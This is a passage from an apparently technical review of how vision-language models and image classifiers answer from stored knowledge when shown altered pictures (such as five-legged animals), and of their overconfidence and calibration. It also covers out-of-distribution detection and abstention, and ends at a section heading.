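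## When stored knowledge overrides the picture

The mirages in the last section came from questions asked without a picture. A VLM can make a related mistake when it does have one. It recognizes the subject, then reports what is usually true of it. Given a picture of a dog with five legs, it may answer that the dog has four.

Ordinary photographs can't expose this mistake. When a model is asked how many legs a dog in a photograph has, the answer "four" is correct whether it comes from counting the legs or from the stored fact that dogs have four. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to contradict a well-known fact. Adding a fifth leg to the dog, for example, makes counting and recall give different answers.

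Bitton-Guetta and colleagues released an early collection of this kind, WHOOPS!, in 2023. It has 500 implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun and a snowman in a desert. Designers made the pictures with image generators, and each comes with an explanation of what is odd about it. Such explanations are hard to score. The largest recent tests rely instead on counting questions, which have one right answer and one obvious wrong answer.

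### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) introduced VLMBias, a set of altered pictures, in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. For the animal pictures, they had one model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each from the side, then add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered car and shoe logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, usually by changing a single element, such as adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe.

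The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests put a false statement in the question, so a wrong answer could come from that statement rather than from a failure to use the picture.

Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%:

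| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |

Two of these tasks don't belong in a test of whether stored facts override counting. The illusion task used yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%, and half of its pictures were the original illusions. In the grid task, one cell broke the pattern of the cells around it, so it conflicted with the rest of the picture rather than with anything the model had learned earlier. The average score on the other five tasks is about 9%.

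Some of those five also require counting many things. A full chessboard has 32 pieces, so a wrong answer there could be an ordinary miscount. The leg questions are more informative because the numbers are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none of them right.

The errors were also predictable. Across all the tasks, 75.70% of the answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had defined in advance, which for a five-legged puma was "4". When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models answered correctly for about 25% of the altered pictures. They usually said yes, so they did worse than they would have by guessing.

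Removing the background raised the average accuracy from 17% to 38%. For animals and logos, this meant cutting the object out of its background. For flags, boards and other diagrams, it meant redrawing the picture without its surroundings or with very different ones. The 21-point gain therefore reflects changes to more than the scenery, so it doesn't show how much a field or a road contributes to a wrong leg count.

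Without the familiar setting, the share of answers that gave the usual number, the expected mistake, fell from 76% to 35%. Accuracy rose about half as much because other wrong answers increased from 7% to 27%. Some errors that looked like pure reliance on memory probably masked poor counting.

### Counting parts in pairs of pictures

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, avoids several of these complications. It has 554 pairs of realistic pictures, mostly with small numbers of parts. Each pair has an ordinary picture, such as a rabbit with two ears, and an edited copy in which the rabbit has four. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including animals, vehicles, buildings and food. The researchers checked every picture by hand and gave each question four possible answers.

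The test covered 16 models, 14 of them open. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The usual number accounted for 77% of the errors on the altered pictures, compared with about a third if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. When the models had to supply the number without options to choose from, accuracy on the altered pictures was 46.8%, and the usual number still made up about three quarters of the errors.

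People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These scores come from majority votes among 25 people who each saw the picture for a few seconds, while each model gave one answer. Voting hides many individual mistakes. If each person were right only 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. So the pictures are clear enough for a group to read, but one person looking for a few seconds would probably score lower than 97.5% on the altered ones.

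The models' scores also varied widely around the average. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, was right on 64.6% of the altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two closed models, had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The researchers turned reasoning off for all these runs, so the figures are for immediate answers and may not reflect the best the models can do.

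The models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the edit removed something, such as a dog's fourth leg, but 22–36% of the time when it added something, such as two more tails. The labeling programs that described a spotless giraffe as spotted also reported a feature that was missing. Ordinary photographs may encourage this mistake, because a dog seen from the side often has one leg hidden behind another, and "four" is still the right answer.

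Accuracy on the altered pictures also fell as the number of parts rose, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more. It did not fall this way on the ordinary pictures, where a model can give the usual number without counting. High scores on ordinary pictures are therefore weak evidence that a model can count.

### Where the extra leg gets lost

A model might miss the fifth leg because its vision encoder loses it or because the language model fails to use what the encoder provides.

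Vo and colleagues trained probes, the simple classifiers used in the mirage experiments, on the output of vision encoders. The probes got 95.26% of the leg counts right, so the extra leg probably doesn't disappear in the encoder. This result must come from open models, because outsiders can't look inside the five closed ones. A probe also learns whatever best separates its training pictures, which may not be a count that the language model can read.

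Alzahrani and colleagues looked at the next stage. The language model in a VLM contains many attention heads, which control how much information each token passes on to the answer. For each token $j$, a head computes a score $z_j$, and softmax turns the scores into weights, just as it turns a classifier's logits into probabilities.

The researchers had marked the altered parts in every picture, so they could measure the weight on the tokens that covered them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, that weight was 35.2% higher when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, it was 19.6% higher. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because some altered parts are easier to see than others.

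To test for a causal effect, they increased the scores of those tokens in a small share of the heads. Adding $\log 2$ to a score doubles the token's weight relative to the others, because $\exp(z_j + \log 2) = 2\exp(z_j)$. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models. This estimate is generous because the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best. The intervention added nothing to the picture, so the models must have had some evidence they weren't using. But too little attention to the right place explains only a small part of the 42-point gap, at least as far as this method can correct it.

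Recognizing the subject seems to be part of the problem. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, presumably because the picture already showed that the animal was a parrot. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The blur could not hide the subject completely, because an unblurred leg or feather still suggests a bird.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) blocked that recognition more directly in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They used a tool that matches the model's internal representation of each picture token to words. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some tokens matched "peacock" and others matched "leg". The researchers then stopped the model from using the "peacock" tokens when it answered. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%,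 and Qwen3-VL 32B's rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less, so this is the best evidence here that recognizing the animal causes some of the wrong counts.

### When the picture wins

Two studies of VLMs whose stored knowledge conflicted with the picture found nearly the opposite. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) took scenes from WHOOPS! and wrote an unfinished sentence for each, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, a small open model called LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, which shows a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 scenes, the common-sense word was more probable than the word that fit the picture only 27% of the time.

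Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five small open models on 469 recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what color the object in the picture was, every model was right at least 86% of the time. When asked what color that kind of object *usually* is, the models were right more than 91% of the time if the picture showed the usual color, but only 18–56% of the time if the object was recolored. The models clearly had the right fact, but the recolored picture overrode it.

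Both studies traced the conflict to a small number of attention heads, mostly in the later layers. Ortu and colleagues strengthened 20 heads that favored the common-sense word and weakened 20 that favored the picture. This raised the share of cases in which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the common-sense word from 27% to 74%. The opposite adjustment lowered it to 16%. Weakening the picture-favoring heads did not affect accuracy on POPE, the test for invented objects, so those heads don't seem necessary for ordinary questions about what is in a picture.

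Lietzow and colleagues switched off the heads involved in the conflict between stored knowledge and the picture, fewer than 5% of the total. This changed 68–96% of the answers to questions about the usual color, from that color to the one in the picture, but at most 7.5% of the answers to questions about the picture. They conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a few specific heads to bring in stored knowledge.

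The strength of the visual evidence probably helps explain why models get the color of blue strawberries right but miscount the legs of five-legged dogs. Blue covers the whole strawberry, so many tokens carry the same information. To count legs, a model has to find several thin parts, separate the ones that overlap and add them up. As with the sheep in the kitchen, expectations matter most when the evidence in the picture is weak. None of these studies tested this explanation by comparing the same models' answers about color and number of parts in matched pictures.

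The choice of examples also makes the two sets of results look more opposed than they are. For the experiment with the heads, Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which the model correctly identified both the color shown and the object's usual color. This excluded every case in which the model said that a blue strawberry in a picture was red, a mistake similar to saying that a five-legged dog has four legs. The experiment therefore explains how a model uses stored knowledge when the question calls for it, but it may not explain why a model uses that knowledge when asked only about the picture.

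Stored knowledge can also override the color in a picture. When Wang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL 32B animals in unusual colors, adding worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy by 15.3 points, so without them it must have been wrong on at least 15% of the pictures. That is close to the error rates of up to 14% that Lietzow and colleagues found for recolored objects. Color conflicts therefore cause some errors of this kind, but far fewer than leg counts do.

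### Warnings, reasoning and closer views

If a model has evidence it isn't using, a better prompt might fix the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the 16 models that some pictures were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People's accuracy hardly changed, at 97.8%. In the VLMBias experiments, asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the picture also helped very little.

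Reasoning before answering helped about as much as the warning. In CounterCount, turning it on for four open models raised scores by 3.8 points on the multiple-choice questions and 4.6 on the open-ended ones. CounterCount did not test reasoning in either closed model, Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so the gain there could be larger or smaller.

Three of the five main models in the VLMBias tests used reasoning but still got almost every leg count wrong. One of them, o3, used none on 36.1% of the questions. On a subset of the tasks, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues describe the decline as overthinking, but models may also reason longer about the pictures that are hardest for them, which would produce the same pattern.

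Tools for cropping and enlarging pictures might help models detect small details like a fifth leg. When o4-mini had such tools, its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, and it used them on just 30% of the questions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), Sun, Tu and colleagues gave models the enlarged views directly. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on average, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

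Without the extra views, GPT-5 was right on 78.3% of the original pictures in that test and 46.7% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The conditions were harsh because the prompt reminded the model of the usual fact before asking the question. The test also included brain scans in which the researchers had replaced the tumor region with the same region from another type of scan, and most people could not judge those either.

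### Worked examples

Showing the models examples with correct answers has produced the largest gains. Wang and colleagues placed up to 32 other pictures in the prompt, each with a question and the correct answer. Before asking about the three-legged peacock, for example, they might show a five-legged dog with the answer "5". Their 1,160 test pictures covered the number of legs, animal colors, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction objects face and the relative positions of objects. About 56% of the pictures were ordinary and 44% were altered.

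Here is the accuracy of five open models on both kinds of picture combined:

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |

Qwen3.5's gain of 30 points is less clear evidence than it seems. Without examples, the model was right on at most 79% of the ordinary pictures, even if it failed on every altered one. Since it also had trouble with ordinary pictures, the examples may have helped partly by showing what kind of answer to give.

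The results for Qwen3-VL are easier to interpret because the researchers scored altered and ordinary pictures separately. With 16 examples, the 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The largest version, with 235 billion weights, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the models had only learned the format from the examples, they should have improved by similar amounts on both kinds of picture.

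Wang and colleagues think of the model as having several ways to answer a question, such as recalling a fact or counting. The probability of an answer $A$ then depends on how likely the model is to use each method $s$, given the picture $I$, the question $Q$ and the worked examples $D$:

$$p(A \mid I, Q, D) = \sum_s p(A \mid I, Q, s)\, p(s \mid I, Q, D)$$

Suppose recall always gives the usual number of legs, and counting gives the correct number 90% of the time. A model that uses recall for 80% of its answers will be right on 18% of altered animals and 98% of ordinary ones. If worked examples reduce that share to 30%, its accuracy will rise to 63% on altered animals and fall to 93% on ordinary ones. The real results for leg counts look similar. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones.

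The same calculation shows that examples can't fully make up for poor counting. If counting were right only 30% of the time, the same change would raise accuracy on altered animals from 6% to just 21%. In the experiment, the examples helped less with four or five legs than with smaller numbers. On pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no stored fact interferes, they helped with some numbers and hurt with others.

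Besides demonstrating counting, the examples gave the model evidence that strange animals were common in this test, because half of them were altered pictures where possible. When five-legged dogs are more likely, a model should give more weight to signs of a fifth leg. That could explain part of the gain, as well as part of the loss on ordinary animals. Users who don't know that a picture is unusual would have no reason to supply such examples.

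Vo and colleagues had also tried worked examples, including five-legged pumas, and found no benefit. Some models gave responses questioning whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues carefully balanced the answers in their examples, but no study has separately tested whether either difference explains the conflicting results. Worked examples can correct many of these errors in some open models, but their value for the leading closed models remains uncertain.

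### Wider tests and newer models

Stored knowledge also covers where objects belong, how they look and how they behave. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced ContraSense, a collection of generated pictures with odd settings, colors, sizes, physics or functions, such as a small boat in a bathroom or a burning ice cube. Each picture has six multiple-choice questions about the objects, their colors, number and relationships, and what is strange about them.

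GPT-4.1 scored highest of the eight models, at 60.03%, compared with 96.04% for people. It scored 86.08% on a similar set of ordinary pictures. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly. If mistakes on the six questions were independent, GPT-4.1 would have answered about 92% of individual questions correctly on the strange pictures and 98% on the ordinary ones. It would still have made about three times as many errors on the strange pictures, but far fewer than the 60% score suggests.

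The ordinary set was also easier because common sense was enough to answer one of its six questions. When Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with noise, the models still averaged over 95% on that question, but they scored much lower on the corresponding question about the strange pictures. Part of the gap between the two sets therefore comes from answers that didn't depend on the picture.

GPT-4.1 did worst on pictures of objects in an impossible state or with the wrong function, such as a banana used as a telephone. It got full credit on 45% of these pictures, compared with 62% of those showing an object in the wrong setting. A model could identify the banana and still misjudge its role in the scene, so these errors may come more from misinterpreting the scene than from failing to recognize the object.

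The models in the ContraSense tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, and CounterCount extends the evidence to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. None of these studies reports results for Gemini 3 or 4, GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

In a small, informal test of Gemini 3 Pro, Batra (2025), in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, drew nine simple pictures with a short computer program, and the model answered all nine questions correctly. Five pictures were plain geometry, such as nested squares to count. The other four were a six-legged cat, a shoe with two stripes, an American-style flag with seven stripes and a chessboard with five pieces. The cat was made of ovals and straight lines on a white background, with evenly spaced legs and the words "Count carefully!" underneath. Gemini 3 Pro could still miscount the legs in a realistic picture of a dog.

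## Why wrong answers come with high confidence

Classifiers often give high scores to wrong labels for strange pictures. Alcorn and colleagues, for example, collected many poses that Inception-v3 had mislabeled with high confidence. A classifier that calls a sheep a cat would do less damage if it gave that label a low score, because a program could then set the picture aside for a person to check.

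### A wide lead without a good match

Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 10 for "cat", 4 for "sheep" and 2 for "dog". Softmax turns these into a probability of 99.7% for "cat". Doubling the logits to 20, 8 and 4 raises it to more than 99.999%, although this adds no evidence that the picture shows any of the three animals. The probability rises because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which also double.

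An orange sheep may look only slightly like a flower, but "flower" can still get a high score if the sheep looks even less like everything else on the classifier's list.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of this. Most image classifiers of the time used ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a straight-line function of the pixels:

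$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, and $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for label $k$ in that region. Multiplying every pixel by a growing number $\alpha$ moves the input outward along a straight line, which eventually enters one last region and stays there. From then on, the gap between two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless their slopes along that line happen to be equal. For almost any starting input, some label $k$ therefore ends up with all the probability:

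$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{\exp(f_k(\alpha x))}{\sum_r \exp(f_r(\alpha x))} = 1$$

The theorem needs only a mild condition, which is that no two labels have identical slopes $v_k$ in the same region.

The theorem doesn't explain the sheep in the kitchen, though. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph's pixel values can't be multiplied by a million, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A kitchen photograph also has about the same range of pixel values as a meadow photograph. The theorem does show that nothing in the design of these networks makes them less confident as inputs get stranger. Some other designs do become less confident. For example, radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, give all labels nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every example.

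### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Classifiers can also give high confidence to meaningless images whose pixel values are within the normal range. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a program that repeatedly changed pictures at random, showed them to a close copy of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, and kept the highest-scoring picture for each of the 1,000 labels. After 5,000 rounds, the network's median confidence for pictures built from regular patterns was 88%, about the same as for real photographs. Many of the patterned pictures scored above 99.99%, although people could not recognize anything in them.

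Pictures that started as random static scored much lower. Their median confidence was 22% after 20,000 rounds, though for 45 labels the program found a picture that scored at least 99%.

The patterned pictures suggest that a network can give a high score based on features that separate one label from the other 999, even when the rest of the object is missing. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the score slightly, which suggests that more copies of a feature made the network more confident.

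Adding a label for nonsense may not be enough to prevent these errors. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks that classify handwritten digits to put these pictures in a separate class, but the same search for high-scoring pictures soon found new ones that fooled the retrained networks. Because the pictures came from such a search, they don't show how often a network is confidently wrong about ordinary photographs.

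### Measuring whether confidence is deserved

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
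|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Above 90% | 500 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 9 points.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.9 points for an older 5-layer network and 16.5 points for a 110-layer ResNet.

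Training probably contributes to this overconfidence. With unlimited data, minimizing the usual loss would produce a perfectly calibrated network. But a large network can learn to label nearly all of its training pictures correctly. It can then reduce its loss further by making its logits larger, as in the doubling example, because few wrong answers remain to raise the loss. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those pictures rose.

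Their remedy, temperature scaling, reverses the doubling. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 10, 4 and 2 give "cat" 93.6% instead of 99.7%. Developers choose $T$ to fit a set of labeled pictures that the network did not train on. Choosing $T$ this way reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5 points to 1.3, and the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5 to 1.9. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the labels, so a sheep labeled "cat" is still labeled "cat".

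The method relies on later pictures resembling the ones used to choose $T$. If they don't, the confidence can be far too high, and an average over mostly ordinary pictures may not reveal it. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 990 ordinary pictures but gives wrong answers at 95% confidence on 10 strange ones. Those 10 pictures add only about 1 percentage point to the ECE of the whole set.

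### Newer classifiers on shifted pictures

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested many ways of estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the difference grew, and methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not always improve it on shifted data.

Later classifiers did better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found that vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. They also lost calibration more slowly as pictures became blurrier or noisier. More training data didn't seem to be the reason, since a 300-fold increase had no consistent effect on the calibration of one family of ResNets. Minderer and colleagues suspect the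 architecture matters.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some still newer classifiers are underconfident on ordinary pictures. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of them correctly, but its expected calibration error was 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. On a new set of ImageNet-style photographs, the newer models' calibration error fell by 2 to 4 points, while the older models' error rose by 2 to 5. The newer models' calibration also remained stable on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network had misread them.

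Some of this improvement comes from two errors canceling out. Suppose a classifier is right on 86% of ordinary pictures, with an average confidence of 77%. If harder pictures reduce its accuracy by 20 points and its confidence by only 11, both will be 66%. The classifier now looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence fell by only about half as much as it should have.

Temperature scaling would remove the initial underconfidence and leave the classifier overconfident on the harder pictures. Hekler and colleagues saw this with EVA, one of the newer models, when temperature scaling raised its calibration error by 3.4 points on the most heavily distorted pictures. They also found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on four medical datasets, so the advantage Minderer and colleagues found for designs without convolutions doesn't hold everywhere.

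### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A program can check whether a picture is unlike the training data before relying on the label's score. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method flags a picture as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest probability is low.

Researchers measure how well this works with a score called AUROC, the probability that the detector correctly ranks one familiar and one unfamiliar picture chosen at random. Guessing gives 50%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 85% for the simplest method with a ResNet-50, on pictures very different from ImageNet's, such as close-ups of textures.

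Unfamiliar pictures are harder to detect when they resemble the known categories. In one comparison from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the simplest method scored 94% on nature photographs but only 77% on categories chosen to be close to ImageNet's. GEN, a method that uses the probabilities of many labels, raised the second figure only to 81%. The paper also traces one apparent advance in detection to differences between image collections. A detector can score well by recognizing which collection a picture came from, even if it can't tell whether the content is new.

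CLIP was trained on far more kinds of pictures than an ImageNet classifier, but it doesn't solve the problem either. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on industrial pictures of almonds. CLIP did poorly at sorting the almonds and at detecting things that did not belong.

These tests mostly use objects that are not on the classifier's list of labels, so any label it gave would be wrong. But "sheep" may well be on the list, in which case it is the best label for a picture of a sheep in a kitchen. A detector that flagged every unusual background could prevent some confident errors, but it would also reject pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

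### What vision-language models say about their confidence

A VLM provides two kinds of confidence. One is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, and the other is a number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared them on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The table shows results for two models on MMBench, a general test, and MMStar, a harder one:

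| Model and test | Token ECE | Stated ECE | Token AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6 | 6.0 | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4 | 21.7 | 74% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4 | 37.6 | 90% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 12.3 | 29.3 | 68% | 44% |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was fairly well calibrated on MMBench, where the model was right about 89% of the time. On MMStar, where it was right about 55% of the time, the probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one (the AUROC) was only slightly above 50%.

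Qwen's 37.6-point gap between confidence and accuracy on MMBench may partly reflect how Dang and colleagues handled missing confidence scores. They recorded 50% whenever a reply didn't include one. Qwen answered about 88% of the questions correctly, so this substitution alone could produce a gap of about 38 points.

Token probabilities can also be useless, even for the same model. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 everyday questions about pictures with an average token confidence of 99.9%, but was right only 55.6% of the time. The paper notes that very short answers may have raised the probabilities, but even so, a user could not have used these probabilities to pick out the wrong answers.

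Asking a model the same question more than once can help detect errors. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA, asked to count the baseball players in a picture of three, answered "Four" with a token probability of 92%. When the researchers sampled several answers to such counting questions, the models often switched between the right number and the wrong one, and that disagreement was a better sign of error than the token probability.

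A model's stated confidence may also have little connection to its answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, had a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, describe a picture, reason about it and answer a mathematical question. They then replaced the answer with a different one and measured the model's confidence again. In 58–72% of comparisons, the confidence hardly changed. Two wrong answers might deserve the same confidence, but in other tests, confidence also seemed to depend little on the model's reasoning. When the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence usually changed by no more than 2 points out of 100. The model was also slightly more confident with all of its reasoning hidden than with three quarters hidden.

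Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on a version of this model with extra training to improve its calibration. That version's confidence was even less sensitive to the answer, hardly changing in 78–89% of comparisons. A model can reduce its ECE by learning roughly how often it is right on each type of question, without evaluating the specific answer. Its confidence would then be unlikely to drop when a familiar-looking question comes with a strange picture.

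*VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced that training method, also examined wrong answers given with relatively high confidence. Most came from misreading the picture or inventing details, and some from relying on expectations over what the picture showed. But the paper counted any confidence above 40% as high, so many of these answers may not have sounded very certain.

Larger models can be better calibrated. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests language models but does not focus on pictures, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an ECE of about 7 points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was 34. None of these studies measured confidence on pictures like the five-legged dog, so they don't show whether the better-calibrated models would report low confidence on one.

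### Why guessing pays

Li and colleagues use an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to offer one reason why VLMs answer even when the evidence is weak. The argument is that the way developers score answers can reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero.

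When a model can't tell whether an object is there, as with the train in the office, its best guess is whatever the scene suggests, so this scoring teaches it to give that answer.

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing is worthwhile only when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

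The argument explains guessing better than it explains high confidence, because a model could guess "no" and add that it is only 55% sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that training on human ratings also contributes, because raters often prefer answers that sound confident and the model picks up this preference. The argument also doesn't fit ordinary image classifiers well, because their training loss heavily penalizes confident errors and they usually have no way to abstain.

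When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, they gave it no credit for admitting doubt, so its improvement can't have come from a reward for abstaining. They did not test the argument by changing the scoring.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changed the scoring for a text-only model. A correct answer or an admission of uncertainty earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned 0. After this training, the model declined 55% of the questions in a trivia test, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. This supports the idea that rewards affect guessing. But a model could get full marks under this scoring by never answering, so a developer also has to preserve its willingness to answer.

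### Getting a model to decline

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested whether VLMs abstain when they should. They took college-level questions about pictures and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by covering or blurring the important part of the picture, or by rewriting the question to ask for something the picture didn't show. They also tried a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers, and a setup in which a second copy of the model checked the first one's answer.

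| Model and setup | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, warning | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5, checker | 53.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checker | 38.2% | 82.9% |

The warning worked well for Claude, raising its abstention rate on the unanswerable questions by 40 points and lowering its accuracy on the answerable ones by only 1 point. The checker caught more of the unanswerable questions but also rejected many good answers. Asking the models to reason step by step, without the warning, hardly changed how often they abstained on the unanswerable questions. On the answerable ones, it raised Claude's accuracy to 68.0% and lowered GPT-5's to 64.1%.

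The models abstained more readily when evidence was missing than when it was damaged or contradictory, in which case they tended to produce an interpretation that made the evidence fit. This is worrying for strange pictures, where all the evidence is present but conflicts with the patterns the model has learned.

Edited pictures may also make abstaining too easy, because a black rectangle is a strong hint that something is missing. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in an earlier test with blanked-out table cells, a simple classifier could identify over 99% of the unanswerable cases from the picture alone. Its own test uses unedited photographs and doesn't offer the model an "unanswerable" option. *Dr. No* (2026) describes another safeguard, used in a test called MM-UPD. A model gets credit only if it answers the solvable version of a question and declines the unsolvable one,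 so a model that declines everything scores zero.

Abstaining is only a partial remedy for strange pictures, because most questions about them can be answered. A person can count the legs on a five-legged dog, so a model that abstains avoids an error but still fails at the task. Abstaining also requires a way to identify doubtful answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of doing this without retraining the model, and none let the model answer enough questions reliably for practical use.

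## How common the errors are and what larger models have changed

How often a model makes these errors depends heavily on how many of its pictures are unusual. A classifier that mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs and 50% of unusual ones would have an overall error rate of about 5.5% if 1 picture in 100 were unusual, but 14% if 1 in 5 were. Average scores on everyday photographs therefore reveal little about the problem, so researchers have built test sets out of harder pictures.

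### ImageNet, collected a second time

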